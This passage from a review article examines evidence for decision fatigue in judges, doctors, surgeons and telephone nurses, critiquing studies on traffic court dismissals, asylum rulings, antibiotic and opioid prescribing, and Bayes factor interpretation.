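Hemrajani and Hobert argued that upholding a charge is the easier option because the judge normally gives the police officer's account the benefit of the doubt at this stage. They based this on interviews with a traffic court judge, which is better support than most studies have for treating one decision as the default.

They then estimated how the chance of dismissal changed with time since the session began, adjusting for the judge, the type of case, the number of charges, whether the driver had a lawyer and whether the driver pleaded guilty. At arraignments, the chance of dismissal fell by about 3 percentage points per hour. The rate was about 30% at the start of a session and under 18% at the end. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes dismissals as becoming more likely, but its abstract and results both show a decline. The fall is equivalent to a d of about 0.37,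 larger than in the bail hearings and about half the size of the newer Israeli figure.

The 30% and the 18% are predictions from a model that fits a straight line, so we can't tell from them whether dismissals fell steadily or dropped in the first half hour and then stayed level. An early change in the kinds of case might produce the second pattern.

The order of cases was also not strictly random. Clerks, lawyers and a judge told the researchers that nobody arranged cases by seriousness and that only school-age drivers could go ahead of their turn. But the court called cases in the order clerks had processed them. If clerks process drivers as they arrive, people who turn up early go first, and they may be better prepared or have cleaner records. A clean record can persuade a judge to dismiss a minor charge, but the researchers had no data on driving records.

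Hemrajani and Hobert recommend limiting the time that judges spend hearing cases, much as the law limits driving hours for truckers. Their main analysis does not establish that this would help, because they count time from zero again when the afternoon session begins at 1pm. They therefore assume that lunch refreshes a judge instead of measuring whether dismissals recover. Researchers did measure recovery in the bail court and found none.

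Hemrajani and Hobert found no effect at trials. They had expected this because judges have more time to weigh the evidence at a trial and more is at stake. Only 1,793 charges went to trial, about a ninth of those that reached a hearing, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect. A judge also makes far fewer decisions in an hour of a long trial than in an hour of forty arraignments, so time since the last break is a poor measure of accumulated decisions when comparing the two.

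### Do tired judges give longer sentences?

Hemrajani and Hobert also used the Arkansas data to test punishment directly. They predicted that fines would rise over a session, because the easiest choice for a tired judge is the statutory maximum, which drivers pay if they settle a ticket without going to court. The time of the hearing did not significantly predict the fine.

This is some evidence against fatigue making judges more punitive, but it concerns small sums. The researchers knew only the total each driver paid, not the fine for each charge. If judges dismissed fewer charges late in the session, the total should have gone up even if the fine for each charge stayed the same. The total did not go up, perhaps because the charges that judges drop tend to be minor ones, such as driving without a seatbelt when the driver is also charged with speeding.

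No published study appears to have tested whether prison sentences change with a case's place in the day or the judge's time on task. One reason is that most American courts do not keep time-stamped records of hearings, as Hemrajani and Hobert point out. *Temporal Frictions and Judicial Outcomes* (2025), a study of sentencing in Cook County, Illinois, from 2020 to 2024, found that longer delays in a case were associated with harsher sentences. But those delays are in how long a case takes to move through the courts, and they don't measure how many decisions the judge had made that day. Complicated and serious cases may also take longer, and the paper does not claim that delays cause harsher sentences.

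#### The clock-change dispute

A better-known claim is that judges give longer sentences after losing sleep. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) found that US federal prison sentences from 1992 to 2003 were about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks went forward than on the Mondays immediately before and after, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*. People lose about 40 minutes of sleep on average when the clocks go forward. Sentences did not differ on the other weekdays after the change, or in the autumn, when people gain an hour.

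The legal scholar Holger Spamann disputed the result. Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, made three objections:

1. The model behind the published figures was not the one that the article described. The one described was better in theory, and it gave no statistically significant effect.
2. Even with the model that Cho and colleagues used, the effect became much smaller and lost significance once Spamann accounted for the judge's choice of whether to impose any prison time.
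3. New data from 2004 to 2016 had no trace of the effect.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the second objection. Suppose a judge sends nine people to prison for 40 months and a tenth for 4 months, an average of 36.4 months. If the judge gives the tenth person probation instead, the average prison sentence rises about 10%, to 40 months, even though the only change was a lighter sentence for one person.

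Spamann also pointed out that the effect was not significant without the control variables, as the original authors had reported in a note. A result that depends on one choice of model and disappears in 13 years of new data is probably a chance finding. Meier and colleagues still cited it in 2025 among the research suggesting that tired judges rule more harshly.

Even if the effect were real, it would come from sleepiness, which can affect a judge from the first case of the morning, and not from decision fatigue. Judges presumably hear similar numbers of cases on the Mondays being compared, so they would tire about equally on both, and the comparison couldn't detect decision fatigue. Spamann's failure to find an effect is therefore no evidence against it. Testing for decision fatigue would require comparing early and late sentences on the same day.

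### When one ruling affects the next

A judge's earlier decisions can influence later ones even when the judge isn't tired. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015) presents evidence from American asylum courts, where judges decide whether people who fear persecution may stay in the country. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely next time, as when someone expects tails after three heads. A judge who has just granted two claims may feel that a third good one in a row is unlikely, and so start the next case slightly expecting to refuse it.

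The data cover 357 judges in 45 courts between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigned cases to judges at random, and judges heard them in the order of filing. They granted about 30% of claims. Chen and colleagues left out judges who nearly always decided the same way and compared consecutive cases of the same procedural type on the same day. A judge was 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one. After two grants in a row, the chance was 5.5 points lower than after two refusals.

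Cases that followed a grant were very slightly stronger than average on the characteristics that usually predict success. The effect on decisions was larger when consecutive applicants had the same nationality, and smaller among experienced judges.

There is no independent way to check whether an asylum decision was correct, but Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in baseball, where cameras record whether a pitch was a strike. Umpires were up to 2 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, even for pitches in the same place, so some of these calls were errors. The effect was about 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and only about 0.2 points for obvious ones, which makes sense if people rely on their expectations when the evidence is unclear. In an experiment with loan officers in India, the effect was about 8 points when their pay did not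 depend on how the loans they approved had performed, and close to zero when it did.

Chen and colleagues also considered whether a strong case makes the next one look weaker. They found little sign of this, but wrote in the 2016 working paper of the same title that they could not completely rule it out. They thought quotas were a less likely explanation, because the most recent decision still mattered after they adjusted for the share of recent cases the judge had granted.

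Hemrajani and Hobert mention the gambler's fallacy as a possible cause of the decline in Arkansas, but the fallacy would not normally produce a decline. Suppose a judge grants 31% of claims after a refusal and 28% after a grant. The judge's overall grant rate settles at about 30% almost immediately and stays there for the rest of the day. The fallacy makes a judge alternate too often between granting and refusing, whereas fatigue should move the judge steadily in one direction. The Israeli parole rulings tended to come in runs rather than alternate.

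### Asylum judges become more lenient

Asylum decisions drift in the opposite direction from the Israeli ones. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, analysed 386,109 asylum decisions and found that judges became more lenient as the sequence went on. The leniency persisted over breaks and was stronger among more experienced decision-makers. The study also covered 20,796 jury decisions from a criminal court in eighteenth-century London.

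Plonsky and colleagues explain the drift by judges' wish to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. At the start of a sequence, a judge has no recent rulings for anyone to compare. Later, a refused applicant might point to someone with a similar claim who succeeded, while a successful applicant has no reason to complain. A judge can therefore avoid awkward comparisons by leaning towards the applicant, the side more likely to challenge the decision. A break would not undo this, because people could still compare later rulings with those made before it.

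The judges did not become stricter again after a rest, as we would expect if fatigue had led them to grant more asylum. Fatigue could have that effect if granting were the easier choice because a refusal invites a challenge, but the easy option would then have to be refusal in Israel and granting in America. The consistency explanation is weakened by the lack of any record of what the judges were worried about. Unlike fatigue, though, it accounts for both the direction of the drift and its persistence over breaks.

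### Comparing the courts

| Study | Setting | Sample | Default option | Effect | Effect of breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | Bail, large US city | 96,318 arraignments, 41 judges | Unclear; tested agreement with prosecutor | Release down about 6 points before lunch and before dinner, level afterwards; agreement unchanged | None found |
| Torres and Williams | Bail, New Jersey | 284 hearings, two judges | Prosecutor's recommendation | Bail amounts affected for both judges; less engagement by one | – |
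| Hemrajani and Hobert | Traffic court, Arkansas | 16,513 charges with a hearing | Upholding the charge; maximum fine | Dismissals at arraignment down from about 30% to under 18%; no effect on trials or fines | Assumed in the main analysis |
| Cho and colleagues, disputed by Spamann | US federal sentencing | Sentences from 1992–2003 and 2004–2016 | None | Sentences 5% longer after clock change in the older data; no effect in the newer | Does not apply |
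| Chen and colleagues | US asylum courts | 357 judges | None | Up to 5.5 points less likely to grant after two grants | Weaker when cases are further apart in time |
| Plonsky and colleagues | US asylum courts | 386,109 decisions | Refusal, on the usual fatigue account | More lenient later in the sequence | Leniency persists |

Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that fatigue matters most when judges make many quick, low-stakes decisions. That fits the difference between the arraignments and trials they studied, but not the differences between courts. Parole has high stakes and shows the largest decline. Bail hearings are also brief and can put someone in jail, yet they show the smallest decline. Local procedure may explain more of the variation than the stakes do, since each court has its own rules about who goes first and which cases drop out before a ruling.

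The lack of recovery after lunch is harder to reconcile with fatigue than the small size of the effects. Small effects could mean that experienced judges cope well with long sessions. But a judge who is tired before lunch should be less tired afterwards, and neither the bail judges nor the asylum judges went back to deciding as they had at the start.

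## Do clinicians treat patients differently later in the day?

Several large studies have found that doctors treat patients differently later in the day. For example, they prescribe more antibiotics and order fewer cancer screening tests. The changes range from about one percentage point to more than thirty. Medicine has an advantage over the courts for this research because clinical guidelines define the right answer for some decisions. But factors other than fatigue could explain the changes, since patients often choose their appointment times and doctors tend to fall further behind schedule as the day goes on.

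### Decisions with a guideline

Antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause most coughs and colds, but patients may expect them, and a doctor who refuses has to explain why. Linder and colleagues (2014) examined 21,867 visits for acute respiratory infections at 23 practices in Boston, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a research digest for doctors. They excluded patients with serious chronic illnesses or with another infection that usually calls for antibiotics. They used national guidelines to divide the visits into those where antibiotics are sometimes appropriate and those where they never are, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

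Doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as the morning and afternoon sessions went on. Compared with the first hour of a session, the odds of a prescription were almost the same in the second hour (odds ratio 1.01), 14% higher in the third and 26% higher in the fourth. In Medical Xpress' *If you want an antibiotic see your doctor later in the day* (2014), Linder attributed the increase to demanding clinics that wear doctors down.

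A Reuters Health report by Doyle, in *'Decision fatigue' may lead to unnecessary antibiotics*, described tired doctors as about 25% more likely to prescribe antibiotics to patients who don't need them. That overstates the effect, because it treats odds as if they were probabilities. The same report puts the afternoon rise among these patients at about 30% to nearly 35%, which is what an odds ratio of 1.26 implies:

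Early odds = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429

Late odds = 0.429 × 1.26 = 0.540

Late rate = 0.540 / 1.540 ≈ 35%

Later in the day, about five more patients in every hundred get an antibiotic they don't need, a relative increase of 17%. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) gives the rise for both groups of visits together as roughly 40% to 48% over the day.

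Unlike most results in this field, this one is evidence about decision quality. By the guideline, prescribing an antibiotic for a "never" diagnosis is a mistake, and doctors made that mistake more often late in a session. This assumes that they recorded diagnoses the same way all day, but a doctor who has decided to prescribe might write down a diagnosis that justifies it. Nobody knows which patients in the "sometimes" group needed antibiotics, so the data provide a false alarm rate but no hit rate. The doctors may have become worse at telling who needed treatment, or just more willing to prescribe to everyone.

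Doctors order fewer cancer screening tests later in the day. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, studied patients at 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey who were due for a test under national guidelines. Ordering the test was therefore normally the right decision, although some patients may have had one elsewhere and others may have refused. Among 19,254 women due for breast screening, doctors ordered it for 63.7% of those seen at 8am, 48.7% of those seen at 11am and about 47.8% of those seen at 4pm and 5pm. Among 33,468 patients due for colorectal screening, the order rate fell from 36.5% at 8am to 23.4% at 5pm. The same research group had earlier found that flu vaccination fell from about 44% of patients in the morning to 32% by the end of the day.

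As the day goes on, doctors prescribe more antibiotics and order fewer screenings. In both cases they move towards the shorter conversation, rather than becoming more likely to say yes or no in general. This fits decision fatigue, but we would also expect it from a doctor who is running late.

The effect of lunch might help to separate the two, and Hsiang and colleagues report that ordering improved slightly afterwards. For breast screening, the raw rate rose from 48.7% at 11am to 56.2% at noon, but the recovery was small after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. Relative to 8am, the adjusted odds of an order were 0.55 at 11am, 0.60 at noon, 0.64 at 1pm, 0.68 at 3pm and 0.49 at 4pm. Less than a third of the morning's fall was recovered, and the odds rose slightly over the early afternoon, when a tiring doctor's should have fallen. For colorectal screening, the adjusted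 odds were lower at noon (0.56) than at 11am (0.64).

### Doctors who run late

Neprash and Barnett tested the effect of running behind schedule separately from time of day. They used records of 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American primary care doctors in 2017. Every patient had a new painful condition and no record of an opioid prescription in the previous year. Prescribing an opioid can end such a visit quickly, because a doctor who withholds one may have to discuss alternatives with a disappointed patient.

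Doctors prescribed opioids at 4.0% of the first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of the 19th to 21st, an increase of about a third. This compares each doctor's early appointments with the same doctor's later ones, so it doesn't depend on some doctors prescribing more than others. If the rate had stayed where it was for the first three appointments, the doctors would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, about one in seven of the total.

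After adjusting for the hour at which an appointment started, Neprash and Barnett found that doctors prescribed opioids more often when they were further behind schedule. The prescribing rate was 4.4% when the appointment began less than ten minutes late and 5.2% when it began an hour or more late.

Judging by these figures, lateness probably explains part of the 1.3-point rise, but not all of it. For a rough upper limit, suppose that every doctor starts the day on time and is an hour behind by the 20th patient. If lateness has the same effect at any hour, it would add a little over 0.7 points, just over half of the rise. If the delay instead grows from 10–19 minutes to 30–39 minutes, which seems more realistic, lateness would add about 0.3 points, or a fifth of the rise.

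Even this comparison doesn't completely separate hurry from fatigue. A doctor who is an hour behind at 3pm has probably had some difficult patients, and may be more tired than a colleague who is on time.

Doctors' use of other pain treatments barely changed over the day. They prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen, at 14.3% of the earliest appointments and 14.6% of the latest, and referred 6.8% and 6.7% of patients to physiotherapy. Neprash and Barnett take this as partial support for the idea that doctors prescribe opioids to move on to the next patient. If late patients were just in more pain, we might expect doctors to use more of every treatment. But severe pain may call for an opioid specifically, and the records did not include how severe the pain was. Tired doctors also did not seem to be replacing these other treatments with opioids, since the other treatments would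 then have become less common.

*The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* compares 15-minute appointments with those of 30 minutes or more, using 45,471 visits to five practices in Minnesota. Among patients with acute pain who had not been taking opioids, opioid prescribing was lower in the short appointments. This makes it harder to assume that lack of time leads to more prescribing. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but receptionists may still have given short slots to people with simpler problems. An appointment planned for 15 minutes is also different from a 30-minute one that a doctor running late shortens to 15 minutes.

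Workload raises a similar problem for research on hand hygiene. Dai and colleagues (2015) reported that hospital staff cleaned their hands less reliably towards the end of a shift. Handwashing hardly involves a decision because staff are following a rule, but the right answer is clear. However, the last hours of a shift may also be busier. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* covered 42,349 occasions on which staff should have cleaned their hands. Compliance was stable up to about 30 such occasions an hour, then fell. A nurse with too much to do in the final hour might therefore skip handwashing even if she wasn't tired.

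### Which patients come late

Patients who come later in the day may also need different treatment. Neprash and Barnett limited this problem by including only appointments booked more than 48 hours ahead, which excludes most people who wake up in pain and take whatever slot is free. Even so, about 30% of patients in the first six appointments had no chronic condition, compared with 37% of those in the 13th to 21st. The researchers adjusted for this difference, and they found a similar rise in opioid prescribing when they analyzed older Medicare patients and commercially insured patients separately.

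Differences between patients are a bigger concern in the Australian study *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), which examined prescriptions for five kinds of medication. It used 262,456 consultations from 2013 to 2016 that 2,909 general practitioners recorded for a national survey. The researchers predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients tend to ask for and that doctors are said to overuse. They also predicted fewer prescriptions for preventive drugs, because the doctor has to remember them, check old test results and persuade a patient who feels well. The odds ratios below are for 15 further patients, about an average day's work.

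| Medication | Prediction | Share of consultations | Odds ratio per 15 patients | Result in 2000–2003 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Rise | 12.1% | 1.087 | Rise |
| Opioids | Rise | 5.3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Benzodiazepines (for anxiety and insomnia) | Rise | 3.0% | 0.937 | No clear change |
| Statins (for cholesterol) | Fall | 3.6% | 0.791 | Fall |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fall | 1.2% | 0.750 | Fall |

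Three of the five predictions held, and the same three held in the older data. Benzodiazepine prescribing fell mainly from the 41st patient onwards on very long days, and Maier and colleagues treat this fall as a probable artefact. Opioid prescribing did not rise as it had in America, and they suggest this is because Australia's stricter rules make opioids the exception rather than the default. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

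The absolute changes are small. After 15 more patients, antibiotic prescribing would rise from the average of 12.1% of consultations to about 13.0%, and statin prescribing would fall from the average of 3.6% to about 2.9%.

The paper's graphs make the changes look larger because they show raw rates. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 10% of their first patients of the day and 16.6% of their 40th. But the adjusted odds ratio of 1.006 per patient would raise 10% to only about 12.3% over the same stretch, so adjustment removes roughly two-thirds of the raw increase. One likely reason is that only doctors with very long lists see a 40th patient, and these doctors may prescribe more antibiotics throughout the day. Adjustment reduces the fall in statin prescribing much less. The raw rate fell from 4.7% to 1.9%, and the adjusted estimate accounts for about three-quarters of that drop.

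A change in the mix of patients over the day could also explain the whole Australian pattern. If patients with long-term conditions book routine check-ups early and people who have just fallen ill fill the later slots, antibiotic prescriptions would rise over the day, and prescriptions for statins and osteoporosis drugs would fall, even if every doctor treated every patient in the same way. Such a shift seems realistic, since later patients in the American opioid data had fewer chronic conditions. Maier and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and several other characteristics, but their data did not distinguish between booked appointments, same-day appointments and walk-ins, or between new prescriptions and repeats, which are common for statins and take little thought.

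Linder's study is less vulnerable to this problem because every patient in it had a respiratory infection. In their Australian study, Maier and colleagues calculated the antibiotic rate across all consultations, so the rate would rise if infections made up a larger share of consultations later in the day.

The early timing of the increases also counts against a simple fatigue explanation. The antibiotic rate in Australia rose most between the first five patients and the next five. In the American opioid data, about a third of the day's increase had happened by the fourth to sixth appointments. Maier and colleagues suggest that doctors quickly lose the motivation to talk patients out of antibiotics. Another possible explanation is that the first few patients of the day are unusual.

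*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* found no rise in antibiotic prescribing later in the day. The share of patients with upper respiratory infections who got antibiotics was 9.7% at 8am and 8.8% at 4pm. The study covered about two million consultations in Israeli army clinics from 2015 to 2019, and the doctors averaged 29 patients a day, which should have made a rise easier to detect. Referrals for spinal X-rays, which the researchers had also chosen as a sign of fatigue, did not rise either. These doctors prescribed far fewer antibiotics overall than those in Boston, so perhaps their patients put less pressure on them.

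Other decisions did change. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at 8am and 8.0% at 4pm. They sent 2.3% of patients to the emergency department at 8am, 3.0% at noon, 2.4% at 1pm and 3.0% at 4pm. The paper attributes both trends to fatigue, but its reasoning is inconsistent. It assumes that prescribing an antibiotic is the easy option, but granting sick leave pleases the patient just as much, so tired doctors should have granted more of it. Soldiers who wake up ill probably go to the clinic in the morning, which could also explain why doctors granted more leave then, and the researchers did not measure how ill anyone was.

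The dip in emergency referrals at 1pm could reflect either recovery after a break or a change in which patients doctors saw. The researchers assumed that doctors had lunch between noon and 1pm, when there were fewer consultations. If doctors saw mainly urgent cases during that hour, referrals would peak at noon and fall afterwards even if no one had rested.

In the American screening data, patients seen early and late in the day may have differed, even though their recorded characteristics were similar and Hsiang and colleagues excluded visits for acute illness. Among women with 8am appointments, 33.2% completed breast screening within a year, about 52% of the rate at which doctors ordered it. Among those with 5pm appointments, 17.8% completed it, about 37% of the order rate. A tired doctor may recommend a scan less persuasively, but women who can see a doctor only after work may also find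 it harder to attend a scan. For colorectal screening, the completion rate was about three-quarters of the order rate at both times.

### Surgeons who see patients in near-random order

Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues' (2019) study of surgeons deals better than the others with patients' choice of appointment time. *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making* examines orthopaedic surgeons' decisions about whether to operate at a hospital in Sweden. *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, an interview with the researchers, reports that the hospital assigned appointment slots without regard to the type or severity of a patient's problem. Surgeons also had no financial reason to operate or not. Patients who saw a surgeon towards the end of a shift were 33 percentage points less likely to get an operation than those seen first.

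That is a very large difference. It is also easy to misreport: the military study gives it as 33%, which would be a much smaller change. But the sample was small, with 848 appointments over 133 shifts, or just over six per shift. Persson and colleagues also estimated that each further patient lowered the odds of an operation by 10.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16%, as the blog Healthcare Economist quotes from the paper. That estimate implies a much smaller fall over a typical shift:

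Odds ratio from first to sixth patient = 0.895⁵ ≈ 0.57

An odds ratio changes a probability most when the probability starts a little above 50% and ends a little below, so the largest possible fall here is from about 57% to 43%, or 14 points. A fall of 33 points would take at least 12 further patients. The 33-point fall must therefore come from unusually long shifts, or from a drop near the end of a shift that the average effect per patient does not capture.

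Assigning slots at random removes differences between patients, but it can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of running behind schedule, because both build up over a shift whoever the patients are. Linköping University (2019), where the researchers work, attributed the result to tired surgeons avoiding big decisions. If so, some patients may have missed an operation they needed. But surgeons might equally operate too readily when fresh, and the study did not follow patients to find out who benefited, so it can't show which decisions were better.

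Across these studies, no single design removes both patients' choice of time and running late:

| Study | Sample | Early to late | Differences between patients | Running late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linder and colleagues | 21,867 visits | Unneeded antibiotics about 30% to 35% in the afternoon | Respiratory infections only | Not measured; used scheduled times |
| Neprash and Barnett | 678,319 appointments | Opioids 4.0% to 5.3% | Booked over 48 hours ahead; adjusted | Tested separately |
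| Maier and colleagues (Australia) | 262,456 consultations | Antibiotics about 12.1% to 13.0% over 15 patients | Adjusted, but type of booking unknown | Not measured |
| Hsiang and colleagues | 19,254 women due for breast screening | Orders 63.7% to 47.8% | Sick visits excluded; adjusted | Not measured |
| Persson and colleagues | 848 appointments | Operations down 33 points | Near-random slots | Not ruled out by random slots |
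| *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* | About 2 million consultations | Antibiotics 9.7% to 8.8%; sick leave 12.4% to 8.0% | No adjustment for severity | Not measured |

### Counting significant results

For a 2025 systematic review, Maier and colleagues registered their plan in advance, searched eight databases and found 14,740 records. They kept 82 studies, of which 72 were quantitative, eight were expert discussions, one was qualitative and one was itself a review. Decision fatigue was supported in 45% of the quantitative tests, including some on decisions about diagnosis, ordering tests, prescribing and other treatment.

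If decisions never changed over the day, only about 5% of tests would be statistically significant by chance, and half of those would be in the wrong direction. The 45% figure is far above that. Selective publication could explain some of the gap, since researchers who find nothing may never publish, but decisions probably do change over the day in many clinics.

Whether a test is significant depends heavily on its sample size, so the 45% figure doesn't show how many clinics have decision fatigue or how much of the evidence is against it. Suppose opioid prescribing rises from 4.0% to 5.3% over the day in every clinic. A researcher who compares 500 early patients with 500 late ones will get a significant result only about one time in six. With 5,000 in each group, the chance is almost 90%. A review of the smaller studies would find that most didn't support the effect, even though it was present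 in every clinic.

Very large studies have the opposite problem, because they can detect differences too small to matter. In the Israeli army data, clinicians granted sick leave to 10.9% of patients at noon and 10.6% at 1pm, a statistically significant difference. A slight change in who comes to the clinic could easily produce a gap of that size.

Counting significant results also doesn't show whether fatigue or something else caused them. If doctors decided differently in the afternoon because they were running late, tests for decision fatigue would still come out positive, and more studies of the same kind would make the wrong explanation look better supported. Maier and colleagues did assess study quality, using the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool and checklists from JBI, an organisation that develops methods for evidence reviews. But the 45% counts tests from weak studies the same as tests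 from strong ones. A more informative approach would be to compare effect sizes in studies that rule out the same alternative explanations, such as the two studies of telephone nurses that reached different conclusions.

Such comparisons are difficult because researchers rarely measure fatigue directly, and they use different substitutes for it. Maier and colleagues note in their Australian study that some use hours into a shift and others use the number of patients seen. Some also assume a steady trend, while others compare blocks of time. The number of patients is also only a rough guide to the number of decisions. Schiessl and colleagues cite research by Ofstad that found an average of 13 clinical decisions per patient contact. At that rate, a general practitioner who sees 15 patients makes almost 200 decisions in a day. But this is an average, and two doctors who have each seen ten patients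 may have made very different numbers of decisions. Maier and colleagues conclude that the research reflects a limited theoretical understanding of decision fatigue, and they call for studies that test competing explanations against each other.

Clinicians recognise decision fatigue as a real problem, according to both the expert discussions in the review and the interviews with intensive care doctors. But these accounts of experience should not count as further support for the 45%. Schiessl and colleagues used their interviews to classify the decisions that doctors believe are most vulnerable to fatigue. They present the classification as a source of hypotheses, which other researchers could test by comparing how the same doctors make different kinds of decision over a shift.

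## Why do two studies of telephone nurses disagree?

The two studies disagree about whether nurses' decisions change between one break and the next. Nurses on a Scottish medical helpline became more likely to refer callers for same-day care the longer they had worked since a break. Nurses on a Swedish advice line made much the same decisions before and after breaks. But neither study found a clear effect of how long a nurse had worked that day in total, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

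### The Scottish helpline

Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, used records from NHS 24, Scotland's national telephone advice service. Researchers had gathered the records between 2008 and 2010 for a study of stress among its nurses. The 150 participating nurses handled a total of 5,325 calls over two shifts each. Allan and colleagues dropped 95 calls that ended without a decision and 1,282 outgoing calls, which left 3,948.

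The researchers called a decision conservative if the nurse sent the caller to another health professional within 12 hours, for example by ambulance or to an urgent appointment with a family doctor. They considered this the easier option because the nurse doesn't have to give detailed advice and can hand over the uncertainty and responsibility. Nurses chose it in 77.9% of calls.

The odds of a conservative decision rose by 20.5% for each hour since the last break. Nurses worked for 2.14 hours between breaks on average, and the modelled chance of a conservative decision just after a break was 75.4%:

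Odds ratio over 2.14 hours = 1.205^2.14 ≈ 1.49

Odds after a break = 0.754 / 0.246 ≈ 3.07

Odds before the next break = 3.07 × 1.49 ≈ 4.57

Chance before the next break = 4.57 / 5.57 ≈ 82%

About seven more callers in every hundred therefore got a same-day referral at the end of a stretch than at the start. The change is smaller when measured by calls instead of hours. The odds rose by 5.5% per call, or about 26% over the average of 4.35 incoming calls between breaks, which means about four more callers in every hundred. This estimate may be smaller because the average leaves out nurses' outgoing calls.

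These figures are adjusted for the hour of the day, the size of the call centre and whether the shift was the nurse's first or second in the study. Neither the number of calls nor the number of hours since the start of the shift made a detectable difference. Allan and colleagues concluded that frequent short breaks would do more good than shorter shifts.

They had no information about what callers said, so they could not tell whether the extra referrals were mistakes.

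#### A busy phone line

The way NHS 24 handled busy periods could produce the same pattern without fatigue. When demand peaked, the service put less urgent callers in a queue, and nurses rang them back later. Allan and colleagues excluded these outgoing calls because the nurses knew beforehand that they were probably not urgent. This was sensible, but the calls left in the data are therefore more urgent on average when the line is busy. Busy periods also have fewer long gaps between calls, so nurses will tend to be further from their last break.

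Suppose, as an invented example, that 75 of every 100 callers need to see someone the same day and that nurses always judge this correctly. When the line is quiet, they refer 75% of callers. When it is busy, the service moves eight of the less urgent callers to the queue, so nurses refer 75 of the remaining 92, or 82%. This increase would account for the whole Scottish effect. Removing eight callers in a hundred is plausible, since outgoing calls made up 24% of the total.

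Adjusting for the hour of the day accounts for regular peaks but not for an unusually busy evening. Queueing would also explain why decisions changed with time since a break but not with time since the start of the shift, because a busy period can come at any point in a shift. The analysis did not adjust for how busy the line was, so this explanation remains a guess, but it is a serious alternative to fatigue.

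### The Swedish registered report

Two members of the Swedish team, Persson and Tinghög, had earlier reported decision fatigue in surgeons, so they were not obvious sceptics. In the registered report, Andersson and colleagues collected 231,076 calls involving 174 nurses from the autumns of 2021 and 2022. That is the figure people usually quote, but the main tests used far fewer calls. The study worked like this:

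1. The researchers' exploration of earlier calls yielded two fair comparisons between tired and rested nurses, and neither showed any sign of fatigue.

2. They derived two predictions from rational inattention theory, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. If tiredness makes listening and questioning more costly, a nurse should gather less information and rely more on what she already expects. She should therefore give her own most common rating for that type of call more often. She should also give higher urgency ratings on average, because a high rating is a safe answer when she hasn't ruled out something serious.

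3. The first comparison used the afternoon hours when shifts overlap. Nurses from the morning shift had already handled 25.6 calls on average, and those from the afternoon shift 4.2.

4. The second comparison used breaks of 8 to 40 minutes with at least five calls on each side and no more than five minutes between calls.

5. They set the standard of proof in advance, using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the number of times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They would count a prediction as supported if either comparison favoured fatigue by more than 10 to 1. They would count it as unsupported only if both favoured no effect by more than 5 to 1 and at least one by more than 10 to 1.

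All four tests favoured no effect. The last column gives the Bayes factor for no effect against an effect in the predicted direction.

| Prediction for tired nurses | Comparison | Calls | Effect (95% credible interval) | Evidence for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own usual rating more often | Overlapping shifts | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 to 1 |
| Own usual rating more often | Before and after breaks | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 to 1 |
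| Higher urgency | Overlapping shifts | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 to 1 |
| Higher urgency | Before and after breaks | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 to 1 |

The researchers also looked at two outcomes they had made no predictions about. Nurses consulted colleagues or outside experts about equally often whether tired or rested. Calls were about 16 seconds longer before a break than after it, but about 15 seconds shorter for nurses at the end of the morning shift than for those starting the afternoon shift. Fatigue could explain either difference, but it is unlikely to explain both because they run in opposite directions.

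#### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

The Bayes factors make the evidence look stronger than it is, especially in the third row. In that row, the nurses who had worked longer gave ratings that were 0.071 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The standard error was 0.038, so the difference would have been significant in a conventional one-sided test (p ≈ 0.03), yet the Bayes factor favours no effect by 22 to 1.

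A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers allow for. Andersson and colleagues described the possible effects using a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Most of the effects under that curve are impossible on a scale only four points long. A small difference counts heavily against a hypothesis that allows for such large ones. If the standard deviation were 1 point, which is still generous, the same data would favour no effect by only about 2.4 to 1.

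The credible intervals are a better guide, because the choice of curve hardly affects them. Each has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, if the model is right. Andersson and colleagues designed the study to detect a d of 0.20, half the effect they had estimated for surgeons. The Scottish odds ratio of 1.49 converts to a d of about 0.22. None of the Swedish intervals for urgency comes near either figure, though the one for overlapping shifts includes effects of up to about 0.10.

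### What the referees objected to

Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* contains the referees' objections and the authors' replies. One of the two referees was Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study. She signed one of her reports jointly with Mona Maier, who led the systematic review of decision fatigue in health professionals.

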